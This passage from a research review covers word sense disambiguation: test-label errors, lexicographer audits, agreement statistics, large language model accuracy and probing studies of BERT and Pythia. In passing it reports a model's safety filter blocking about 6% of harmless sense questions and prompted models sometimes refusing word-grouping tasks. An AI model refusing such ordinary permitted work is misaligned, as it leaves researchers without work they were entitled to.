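Some of the labels are obviously wrong. In a sentence about companies with "close ties" to the Iraqi Oil Ministry, the official label for "ties" was the sense meaning a contest that ends with equal scores.

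The systems also made many mistakes of their own. On the hard core, they chose WordNet's first sense between 63% and 80% of the time, though it was correct for only 2% of the words. In a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind", one system chose the literal sense of "wind", moving air.

Maru and colleagues then had the linguist correct the labels, which left a revised test set of 4,917 words. On these words, the corrections raised the seven systems' scores by 1.6 to 3.6 points but did not change their ranking. Comparisons between models, such as BERT and SenseBERT, may therefore be more reliable than the scores themselves.

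The audit also gives a rough limit on how much of frozen BERT's low supersense score could come from bad test labels. The linguist found the wrong sense on about 440 words. Frozen BERT-large made about 2,370 errors on SemEval-SS, so these labels could account for at most 19% of them. Adding the words with no suitable sense and those with the wrong form or part of speech brings the total to about 990, or 42% of the errors. The true share is probably well below either figure, because a wrong sense often has the right supersense. These estimates rest on one person's judgement and leave out the test set that the linguist did not check.

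### A second audit by three lexicographers

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that remained after the first audit. Most of the team works for Glite, a company building a dictionary for language learners. They had eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 choose a sense for each of the 4,917 words, and flagged the 363 words for which at least six versions chose a sense that differed from the label.

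Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each flagged word, or said they could not answer. They worked independently and did not know the existing label. However, the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or automatic systems had marked as plausible. The instructions warned that the right answer might not be among them, but nobody measured whether the highlighting influenced the lexicographers.

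A sense became the label if at least two lexicographers agreed on it. This rule changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. It removed the other 56 words, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because they could not agree. In one removed sentence, a writer wished that politicians would be "mute", but WordNet's only sense for the word was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

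The 211 changes do not give an error rate for the whole test set, because the lexicographers saw only labels that differed from the answers of most versions of GPT-5.5. Since only those labels could change, the selection also gave GPT-5.5 an advantage. When Philippov and colleagues regraded each system's existing answers, GPT-5.5 gained 3.8 points from the new labels. BEM, the BERT-based system by Blevins and Zettlemoyer that matches words with definitions, gained only 0.4 points, because the new labels made 95 of its wrong answers right but 79 of its right answers wrong.

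Such errors in the test labels matter a great deal for recent models, which score around 95% on the corrected set, but correcting them would probably make little difference for a probe that gets a third of words wrong.

### How often experts agree

All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 flagged words. Any two of them agreed 54% of the time on average. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

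κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.537, close to the raw figure, because P_e was under 2% when calculated over all the senses in the data. A stricter calculation, based on how many senses each word has, gives 0.43. The flagged words are unusually hard, so neither number describes ordinary text.

Philippov and colleagues then kept the same answers but treated related senses as one. They used Glite's own groups, WordNet's supersenses, and the CSI and WordNet Domains labels that Lacerra and colleagues had tested with BERT. The last column shows how accurate three leading models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were, on average, when tested on the 307 flagged words that kept a label:

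| Senses | Agreement among lexicographers (κ) | Accuracy of three leading models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine WordNet senses | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2% |
| CSI | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| Supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| Glite's groups | 0.740 | 87.0% |

Merging senses can only turn disagreements into agreements, so some increase was inevitable. To measure this effect, the researchers merged each word's senses into random groups of the same sizes as Glite's. Across 1,000 random versions, κ rose by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.20 for the real groups. Model accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 for the real groups. Glite's groups therefore merge many of the senses that people and models confuse. The CSI labels also did better than random grouping, but there is no such comparison for supersenses.

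On fine senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with each other (κ of about 0.55 versus 0.60). With Glite's groups (0.812 versus 0.805) and with supersenses, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Glite has a commercial interest in its groups, and one of the three lexicographers is an author of the paper, so the results for the public label sets are important support.

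### Retraining older systems on new labels

The training labels may have a larger effect than the test labels. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 sense-labelled words in SemCor, at a cost of $866. They gave it each word with several surrounding sentences and all of the word's WordNet senses. Its choice differed from the original label for 21.3% of words overall and 29.9% of verbs. The choices of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, differed from the original labels at almost the same rate.

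The researchers then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, on the new labels without changing their designs or training settings. ESCHER takes a sentence and the definitions of all the target word's senses, and marks the definition that fits. ConSeC extends ESCHER. A fourth system, Glite LENS, was new. It has the same basic design as BEM, but its two encoders are copies of ModernBERT, a more recent model of BERT's type, and together have 298 million parameters.

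| System | Standard test set, old → new training labels | Gain | Test set corrected by Maru and colleagues, old → new training labels | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 3.4 | 77.2 → 83.3 | 6.2 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 2.8 | 79.3 → 84.8 | 5.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 2.4 | 82.3 → 87.6 | 5.3 |
| Glite LENS | 80.8 → 83.6 | 2.8 | 82.1 → 87.4 | 5.2 |

Gemma's labels also raised the scores of the three older systems, by 2.0 to 2.5 points on the standard test set and 4.2 to 5.7 on the corrected one. Replacing BEM with the newer Glite LENS added another 2.6 points on the standard test set, about as much as GPT-5.5's labels had added to BEM's score.

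The retrained systems agreed better with the labels in both test sets. People assigned those labels before GPT-5.5 existed, so learning to imitate GPT-5.5 would not by itself explain the improvement. The gains were also larger on the corrected test set, as expected if the new training labels were more accurate.

The gains came entirely from words whose correct sense was not the first in WordNet. Accuracy on these words rose by 12 to 18 points, while accuracy on first senses fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. GPT-5.5 had also chosen the first sense less often (68.1%) than SemCor's annotators (73.7%). The annotators may therefore have chosen first senses too readily, which is a consistent mistake that a classifier can learn. This could partly explain why Blevins and Zettlemoyer's frozen BERT classifier did so much worse on less frequent senses.

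These changes don't show that a fifth of SemCor's labels are wrong, because no lexicographer checked them and some involve senses that are hard to tell apart. For example, in a sentence about restricting employee benefits, GPT-5.5 changed the label from "place restrictions on" to "place limits on". The experiment also didn't test a linear probe on frozen embeddings. A probe might benefit less from the better labels than the four systems did, because they could adapt their encoders and a probe can adjust only its own weights.

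### Disagreement about where one sense ends

Zhou and colleagues studied a related problem with the Word-in-Context task (WiC), which does not define how large a difference in meaning should count. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with and without giving them a list of the word's possible senses. They paired sentences from CoarseWSD-20, the dataset of 20 clearly ambiguous nouns, for an easy version of the task and made new pairs from WordNet's example sentences for a harder one.

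| Task | Reasoning before answering | Without senses | With senses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse senses | No | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Coarse senses | Yes | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine senses | No | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine senses | Yes | 66.8% | 71.4% |

Listing the senses helped in all four cases. Without a list, the models tended to classify pairs as different in meaning when the labels marked them as the same. On coarse senses, without a list or reasoning, they correctly classified 94.0% of the pairs with different meanings but only 55.8% of those with the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues caution that a list of definitions also gives a model more information about the word, so the improvement may not come only from specifying how fine a distinction to make.

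They also had people review samples of the models' errors. The reviewers thought the model was right and the official answer wrong in 39 of 120 coarse cases and 76 of 140 fine ones. They found the sense distinctions too fine in 32 coarse cases and 31 fine ones. But the largest category of coarse cases was the 54 in which the model had misidentified a sense, so labels and sense boundaries explain only some of the coarse errors. The reviewers read the model's reasoning before judging it, which may have made them more sympathetic to its answers.

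A supersense probe's level of detail is set by a fixed list of categories. The probe is trained without definitions of those categories, so it learns only from labelled examples where WordNet's editors put the line between an act and an event. Inconsistent examples make that line harder to learn.

### Are word senses discrete?

All of these corrections assume that a word has a right sense in each sentence. Kilgarriff rejects this assumption in *I don't believe in word senses* (1997). Lexicographers group examples of a word in use by similarity, and he argues that the right grouping depends on its purpose, so without a purpose "word senses do not exist". For example, translation and search might require different senses of the same word.

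He accepts that some words are clearly ambiguous. If Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes, either they both brought fish or they both brought weapons. In other cases, the context only brings out different sides of a single meaning. People oil the chain of a bike, dry its frame and enjoy its speed, but "bike" means the same thing each time.

Words such as "beans", which can refer to plants in a garden or food in a pan, fall between these extremes. Dictionaries disagree about whether these are separate senses. The usual test is to ask whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" could mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food. Kilgarriff finds that such tests work when the answer is already obvious but help little when it is not.

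In *Graded Word Sense Assignment*, Erk and McCarthy (2009) note that researchers kept building disambiguation systems that choose a single best sense, even though specialists in word meaning widely dispute that senses have sharp boundaries. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) instead asked several annotators to rate how well each dictionary sense applied to a word, and kept all the ratings. The web page for their earlier study, *graded sense and usage annotation*, reports that such ratings correlate with conventional labels but weaken the case for sharp boundaries.

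Graded labels would change which probes look good. Take a court ruling that mentions "no evidence" that a jury acted out of passion. Two of Glite's three lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", which is in noun.cognition, and one chose the legal sense, in noun.communication. If q(z) is the share of annotators who chose category z, a graded loss is

L = −Σ q(z) log p(z | h).

Suppose that one probe gives cognition 45% and communication 55%, while another gives them 99% and 1%. Ordinary scoring marks the first probe wrong and the second right. With graded labels, the first has a loss of 0.73 and the second 1.54, because the second gives only 1% to a reading that an expert preferred.

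The main reply to Kilgarriff is that people can reproduce many sense distinctions if the senses are coarse enough. Glite's groups produced unanimous answers for 43% of the flagged words on which the lexicographers had disagreed. For nouns such as "crane", separate labels for the bird and the machine seem adequate. But the lexicographers still disagreed about 37% of the flagged words after the merging. The label sets in the comparison also all divide WordNet differently, so coarse senses can be reliable without being the only reasonable way to divide a word's meaning.

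### Which doubts remain with supersenses?

Levine and colleagues chose supersenses to avoid arbitrary distinctions. WordNet's editors did not design these categories to merge the senses that people confuse, however, and the match is uneven. WordNet's code for each sense includes the number of its supersense, so it is possible to check some of the cases that Philippov and colleagues describe:

| Word | Competing senses | Supersenses |
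| --- | --- | --- |
| "week" | seven days from Sunday; any seven days | noun.time for both |
| "says" | expresses in words; states as an opinion | verb.communication for both |
| "fields" (at an auction) | farmland; places with oil underground | noun.location for both |
| "country" | territory; political body | noun.location; noun.group |
| "evidence" | basis for belief; legal proof | noun.cognition; noun.communication |
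| "study" | investigation; written report | noun.act; noun.communication |
| "local" | of a particular place; of town government | adj.pert; adj.all |

Supersenses remove the doubtful distinctions for "week" and "says", but they also merge farmland with oil fields, which all three lexicographers separated easily. They keep the distinctions for "country" and "evidence", on which the lexicographers disagreed. For "study", all three chose the "report" sense, but only because the next sentence mentioned a report, so a probe that receives a single sentence would lack the information needed to choose.

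Philippov and colleagues also compared several ways of grouping the senses of 100 ambiguous words with the divisions in five professional dictionaries. Supersenses matched the dictionaries' consensus 58.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for CSI and 76.5% for Glite's groups. A probe could therefore separate meanings much as a dictionary does and still make many errors when scored against supersenses.

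Label errors matter least for adjectives and adverbs, but only because their supersenses carry so little information. The lexicographers corrected the sense of "however" in one sentence from "despite this" to "by contrast", but both senses are adv.all. They also changed one subtle sense of "inherent" to another within adj.all. But the dispute about "local" would affect a supersense score, because one of the two senses is in adj.pert, the category for relational adjectives.

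Nobody appears to have rerun the SemEval-SS probe on corrected labels. Levine and colleagues trained it on SemCor's original labels and tested it on the uncorrected collection. A rerun would take little work, because the corrected test sets and the relabelled SemCor are public, and a program can convert each sense to its supersense. Training one probe on the old labels and another on the new, then testing each on both the old and corrected test sets, would separate the effects of training errors from those of test errors.

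Better labels would probably raise frozen BERT's score by a few points. They are unlikely to close most of the gap, since fine-tuned BERT-large and frozen SenseBERT-large both scored more than ten points higher with the same flawed labels.

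## Word senses in large next-word models

Large next-word models gain the most from corrected labels, and their pre-training also rewards only the right word form. If predicting word forms were what made senses hard to learn, these models should do poorly on senses too.

### Choosing a sense from a list

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) asked instruction-following models to choose the sense of a word. According to Philippov and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 83.2 on the test set corrected by Maru and colleagues when the prompt included a few solved examples. ConSeC, the best specialised system in the comparison, scored 83.0. On a random sample of 400 words, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25, a difference of 35 words. Rewording the prompt could change a model's score by about five points.

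By September 2026, the best models scored much higher. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 words, each with at least two listed senses, using labels that their lexicographers had corrected. The prompt included the sentence containing the word, the five sentences before it and the one after it. It also listed the word's WordNet senses with definitions, synonyms and examples, and the model answered with the number of a sense.

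| System | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.6% |
| ConSeC | 84.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 77.2% |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% |
| WordNet's first sense | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% |

The top three are too close to rank reliably. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked about 6% of the questions, so a related model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those.

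These scores are not directly comparable with the expert's 91.25, because Meconi and colleagues used the earlier labels. With those labels, the best model in the 2026 comparison scored 92.1. The expert's score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the model roughly matched this expert but did not clearly outperform them.

GPT-5.5's supersense score is again at least as high as its fine-sense score of 95.6%. Models trained to predict the next word can evidently choose senses very accurately, but not all do. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the same basic objective, did worse than a rule that ignores the sentence.

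### Why these scores differ from a probe's

GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% on SemEval-SS and frozen BERT-large scored 67.3%, but this difference is weak evidence about their training objectives. This is partly because GPT-5.5 received a list of possible senses, whereas BERT's classifier apparently had to choose among all 45 supersenses. Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as upper bounds on what the models would achieve without the list.

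The labels also differ. When Philippov and colleagues graded the same answers against the original labels, the best next-word model, GPT-5.5, scored 85.4, and BEM, a fine-tuned BERT system, scored 76.6. That is a gap of about nine points with the same words, labels and lists of senses.

To test whether listing the most frequent sense first had helped, Philippov and colleagues gave five models the same senses in random order. The first sense listed was then correct for 25.2% of words, down from 61.6%, but the models' accuracy fell by only 0.23 points on average. They chose the same sense as before about 96% of the time, so they were not simply picking the first option.

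The extra sentences in the prompt mattered somewhat more. With a shorter prompt that contained only the target sentence, definitions and at most one example per sense, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.2 to 94.2 at the same level of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 94.2 to 91.8. The shorter prompt also left out synonyms and changed the answer format, so the missing sentences explain only part of these drops.

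Another difference is that developers train these models further after next-word pre-training, to follow instructions and often to reason before answering. Fine-tuning on the task itself can have an even larger effect. Philippov and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Llama 3.1 8B scored about 56 on English without fine-tuning and 86.5 with it. As with BERT, a low score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how well the model could learn the task.

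In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) fine-tuned models with at most four billion parameters on a dataset rich in rare senses. Two of the models performed about as well as GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger model that had no task-specific training. One version of the method trained models on explanations of why the correct sense fitted and the others did not, and it needed only about 10,000 examples to match a version trained on 101,000. However, a larger model wrote the explanations, so the small models could have gained new information about senses from them, as well as learning to use information they already had.

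Writing out its reasoning before answering can improve a model's accuracy without changing its weights. Zhou and colleagues also asked their six open models to choose from a list of senses for the nouns in CoarseWSD-20. The smallest Mistral model scored 68.8% when it answered immediately and 89.2% when it reasoned first. A linear probe uses a vector computed in one pass through the network, so it cannot benefit from such reasoning.

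On these easy distinctions, scale brought little advantage over BERT. Llama 3 70B scored 97.0% with reasoning, while frozen BERT-large, which is about 200 times smaller, scored 95.8% in the earlier study by Loureiro and colleagues. BERT's classifier used labelled examples of each sense, which Llama did not have, and the two studies used different sets of sentences from the collection. Even so, frozen BERT trails the latest models by a very large margin on other tests, so the size of the gap depends on the task.

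Large next-word models have probably also been trained on a lot of text about word senses. WordNet, other dictionaries and the standard test sets have been public for years, so this text very likely includes some of them. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, which explains many words, but a web-scale collection contains far more definitions and usage examples. A model could therefore learn about senses from dictionary text as well as from ordinary uses of each word.

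Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain most of GPT-5.5's score. For 190 words, it chose a different sense from the published label, and the lexicographers later adopted that sense. A model repeating memorised answers would have given the published label. These 190 cases are not a fair sample of its accuracy because of how words were selected for review.

A much smaller model pre-trained to predict masked words can come fairly close to these scores when it is then trained on good sense labels. Glite LENS, which is built on ModernBERT, scored 90.5% on the lexicographers' labels after training on SemCor with labels from GPT-5.5, and 83.5% after training on SemCor's original labels. Philippov and colleagues treat the higher score cautiously because GPT-5.5 both produced the training labels and helped select the test labels for review.

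### Supersenses in the readout

Probes allow a closer comparison with BERT because they examine what next-word pre-training produces before any instruction training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to the readout of Pythia-160M, a next-word model with 160 million parameters. Like BERT's, this readout has one row for each word piece. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so He and colleagues could follow how these rows changed.

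They used the 35 WordNet supersenses that had at least 20 whole words in Pythia's vocabulary. For each supersense, they trained a linear probe on two-thirds of the rows to separate words in that category from all other words, then tested it on the remaining third. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of category members and the share of non-members that the probe classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%, however rare the category is.

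The median balanced accuracy across the 35 probes was 0.499 before training, about the same as guessing, and 0.874 in the final model. Some of this accuracy could have come from pairs such as "dog" and "Dog", with one form in the training set and the other in the test set. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split, the final median was 0.841.

All 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. He and colleagues counted a category as decodable once its probe's accuracy was at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its starting value, in three successive saved copies of the model. When the forms of each word were kept together, 34 categories met this standard by step 1,000.

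Several controls make it unlikely that the probes were just detecting common or short words. He and colleagues trained other probes on properties such as a word's frequency, its length and the size of its readout row. They also tested random groups of words with similar properties, and shuffled the category labels among similar words. By step 1,000, all 35 supersense probes did better than at least 95% of the random-group and shuffled-label tests.

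This is good evidence that predicting word forms can organise a vocabulary into WordNet's categories without sense labels, as the distributional hypothesis would suggest.

A balanced accuracy of 0.874 on separate yes-or-no questions is much easier to achieve than choosing the right supersense from 45 for 87% of words. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 words belong to a category, and a probe correctly classifies 87.4% of members and 87.4% of non-members. It would find about 87 members but also wrongly include about 1,247 other words, so fewer than 7% of the words it selected would belong to the category.

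The rows also represent word forms regardless of context. A probe might learn that "bass" resembles other words for food, but it cannot distinguish whether a particular use of "bass" means the fish or the instrument. To compare Pythia with BERT on SemEval-SS, researchers would need to probe Pythia's hidden vectors at labelled occurrences of each word.

### Information before it affects the output

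He and colleagues probed hidden vectors for grammatical information and found that it could be present before the model's predictions reflected it. In one task, the model had to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". By training step 512, a linear probe on the last hidden vectors of Pythia-6.9B, a larger model in the same series, could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choices between the two verb forms were still no better than chance.

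The probe and the readout can disagree because they use different directions in the vector. The model prefers "are" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0,

where h is the hidden vector and w_are and w_is are the two readout rows. Suppose that h is (1, 2) after a plural subject and (1, −2) after a singular one. If the rows differ by (0.5, 0), the result is 0.5 in both cases, so the model always chooses "are". A probe that reads the second number gets every case right. If training changes the difference between the rows to (0.5, 1), the results become 2.5 and −1.5, and the model's choices become correct too.

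Probes that read only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the words alone did not reveal the answer. He and colleagues also read the step-512 vectors with readouts from other stages of training, excluding the final one. Even the best of these did no better than chance, so an immature readout was not the only cause of the delay. The hidden vectors also had to change before the model's output could reflect the information they contained.

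In the smaller Pythia-1B, the final readout seemed to decode early vectors better than the early readout did. At step 1,000, switching to the final readout raised accuracy on the verb task from 80.0% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to align it with the early one, accuracy was only 56.6%. The improvement therefore depended on how the two readouts were oriented, which makes it harder to interpret.

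He and colleagues then trained small models with different learning rates for the readout. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier, and the model's predictions caught up sooner with the information in its hidden vectors. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. They trained each 31-million-parameter model only once, so the timing in larger models remains uncertain.

The delay was greatest early in training, and on several tasks the predictions caught up later. The results show that a model can learn a distinction before it learns to use it in predictions. Because the gap often closed, they do not suggest that the hidden vectors of a finished model such as BERT generally contain much more than its predictions can use. The hidden-vector tasks concerned verb agreement, names and numbers, so it is unknown whether the same delay occurs with word senses.

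### Similar vectors with different predictions

Hidden vectors for two senses can also be similar yet lead to different predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) studies this in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. According to the summary in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, the vectors for an ambiguous word's two meanings are furthest apart in the middle layers and become similar again near the end, even as the predictions continue to diverge.

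The experiment swapped a layer's vectors between sentences that used the word differently and checked whether the predictions changed to match. Swaps in early layers had little effect, while swaps in late layers largely determined the output. A strong effect at the last layer is partly guaranteed, because only the readout comes after it. The effects in Llama's middle-to-late layers are more informative, because more layers follow them.

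Similar vectors can produce different predictions. For example, the vectors (50, 2) and (50, −2) have a cosine similarity of 0.997. If the readout row for "trout" equals the row for "guitar" plus (0, 1), "trout" scores 2 points higher than "guitar" with the first vector and 2 points lower with the second. The higher-scoring word is then over seven times as likely as the other in each case.

This is a problem for methods that compare whole vectors, such as clustering and nearest neighbours, but a trained linear probe can give more weight to the small component that matters. The best layer may also depend on the type of model. The *Technical Manual* cites a study of Llama 2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas later layers are usually more informative in BERT-like models. This may help explain why GPT-2's last layer did poorly with rare senses in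 Gessler and Schneider's study.

### Common and rare meanings of "may" and "must"

Başar and colleagues found that next-word models could fall back on a word's common meaning when the sentence gave too little evidence before it. One of the datasets for their nearest-average test contained isolated sentences from European Parliament debates and film subtitles. The table compares accuracy on each sense with how common it is in corpora of American English:

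| | "may", permission | "may", belief | "must", obligation | "must", belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of uses in corpora | 17% | 83% | 84% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-2 | 26% | 99% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27% | 99% | 98% | 19% |

The two next-word models nearly always recognised the common sense and usually missed the rare one. RoBERTa, a masked-word model, did well on all four. Başar and colleagues suggest that this is because it could use the words after the verb. For example, "must be" and "must have" often express a belief, but GPT-2 computes its vector for "must" before it reaches "be" or "have".

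GPT-2 did much better on sentences written to establish the meaning before the word appeared, classifying between 95% and 97% of the examples of each sense correctly. Pythia scored between 90% and 100%. Both models' vectors therefore separated the senses, including the rare ones, when the necessary evidence came first.

Frequency does not explain all the results. On recordings of speech between mothers and young children, GPT-2 recognised only 27% of the uses of "may" that expressed a belief, although "may" usually has this sense in general text. That result comes from just 16 examples. Başar and colleagues also took the frequencies from earlier corpus studies rather than counting the senses in each model's training text.

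The models' predictions gave some further support to the frequency explanation. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia all tended to assign a higher probability to "may" when it expressed a belief and to "must" when it expressed an obligation. A model can thus distinguish two meanings in context and still give the more common one a higher probability.

### Discovering senses without a list

Prompted models do much worse when they have to work out the senses themselves. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* gave them sentences containing the same word and asked them to group its uses by meaning. The words came from SemCor, and many had only one sense, so the models also had to decide whether to divide the uses at all.

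The score combines two averages. For each occurrence, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of its sense that ended up in the same group. The results on the development data were:

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All uses of a word in one group | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, a masked-word model with several vectors per word | 73.0 |
| Clusters of BERT-large embeddings | 71.1 |
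| GPT-4o | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 |

When one sense of a word dominates, a system can score well by putting every use in one group. If nine of a word's ten uses have the same sense, a single group scores 90. A system that correctly separates the tenth use, but needlessly splits the other nine into groups of five and four, scores only 71.

GPT-4o's poor score contrasts with the 83.2 it scored when choosing among WordNet's senses. The tests use different words and measures, but the contrast suggests that giving a model the senses removes much of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that models were better at judging whether two uses of a word had the same meaning when given a list of senses.

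Some of the failures had little to do with meaning. After about 300 examples, the Llama models tended to stop, repeat earlier output or produce irrelevant sentences. All the prompted models sometimes returned a refusal or a request for a list of senses instead of an answer. The experiment also used a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and did not test the latest models.

The best system used Wiktionary to fine-tune BERT, supply extra examples and decide how many groups each word needed. It scored 76.0 on the separate test data, compared with 74.4 for the baseline of one group per word. This small improvement suggests that part of the problem is deciding where to draw boundaries, which a dictionary can help with.

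### Comparing the two objectives fairly

Large next-word models differ from BERT in size, training text and design as well as in objective, so their success cannot show which objective is better for learning senses. *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models*, by Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), addresses the question directly. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, can use words on both sides of the target word, while decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, use only earlier words. Sumanathilaka and colleagues report the finding that encoder-only models can outperform decoder-only ones at word sense disambiguation. Because existing models of the two types also differ in size, training text and design, this finding does not isolate the effect of the objective.

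*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduces pairs of models that allow a cleaner comparison between masked-word and next-word training. Each pair has one model of each kind, trained on the same data with the same architecture and recipe. Neither this study nor the comparison of 38 models by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues appears to test word senses. When the latter study labels individual words, it mainly labels types of names.

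Başar and colleagues provide a roughly matched test of senses, though with very small models. They used versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with 12.7 and 14.8 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same text. One pair learned from Wikipedia and another from speech to children. Their accuracy on "must" was:

| Test sentences | RoBERTa, Wikipedia | GPT-2, Wikipedia | RoBERTa, child speech | GPT-2, child speech |
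| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written to make the sense clear | 38% | 66% | 55% | 64% |
| Parliament debates and film subtitles | 77% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Mother–child speech | 89% | 74% | 83% | 74% |
| Mother–child speech with earlier utterances | 91% | 63% | 90% | 73% |

The next-word models did better when the deciding evidence came before the verb, while the masked-word models did better on conversations between mothers and children. Access to later words may explain the masked-word models' advantage. If so, the advantage comes partly from their architecture and not just from their training loss.

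The 38% accuracy may be a result of the test's design. Each carefully written sentence had a partner with the same clause around "must" but the opposite meaning. If a model's vector depended mostly on that clause, the partner could pull the average for the wrong sense closer to the sentence being tested. This would push accuracy below chance even if the model had learned nothing misleading about "must".

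Both pairs learned from about five million words, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion. Their results may therefore be better evidence of what each objective teaches from very little text than of what commonly used models learn.
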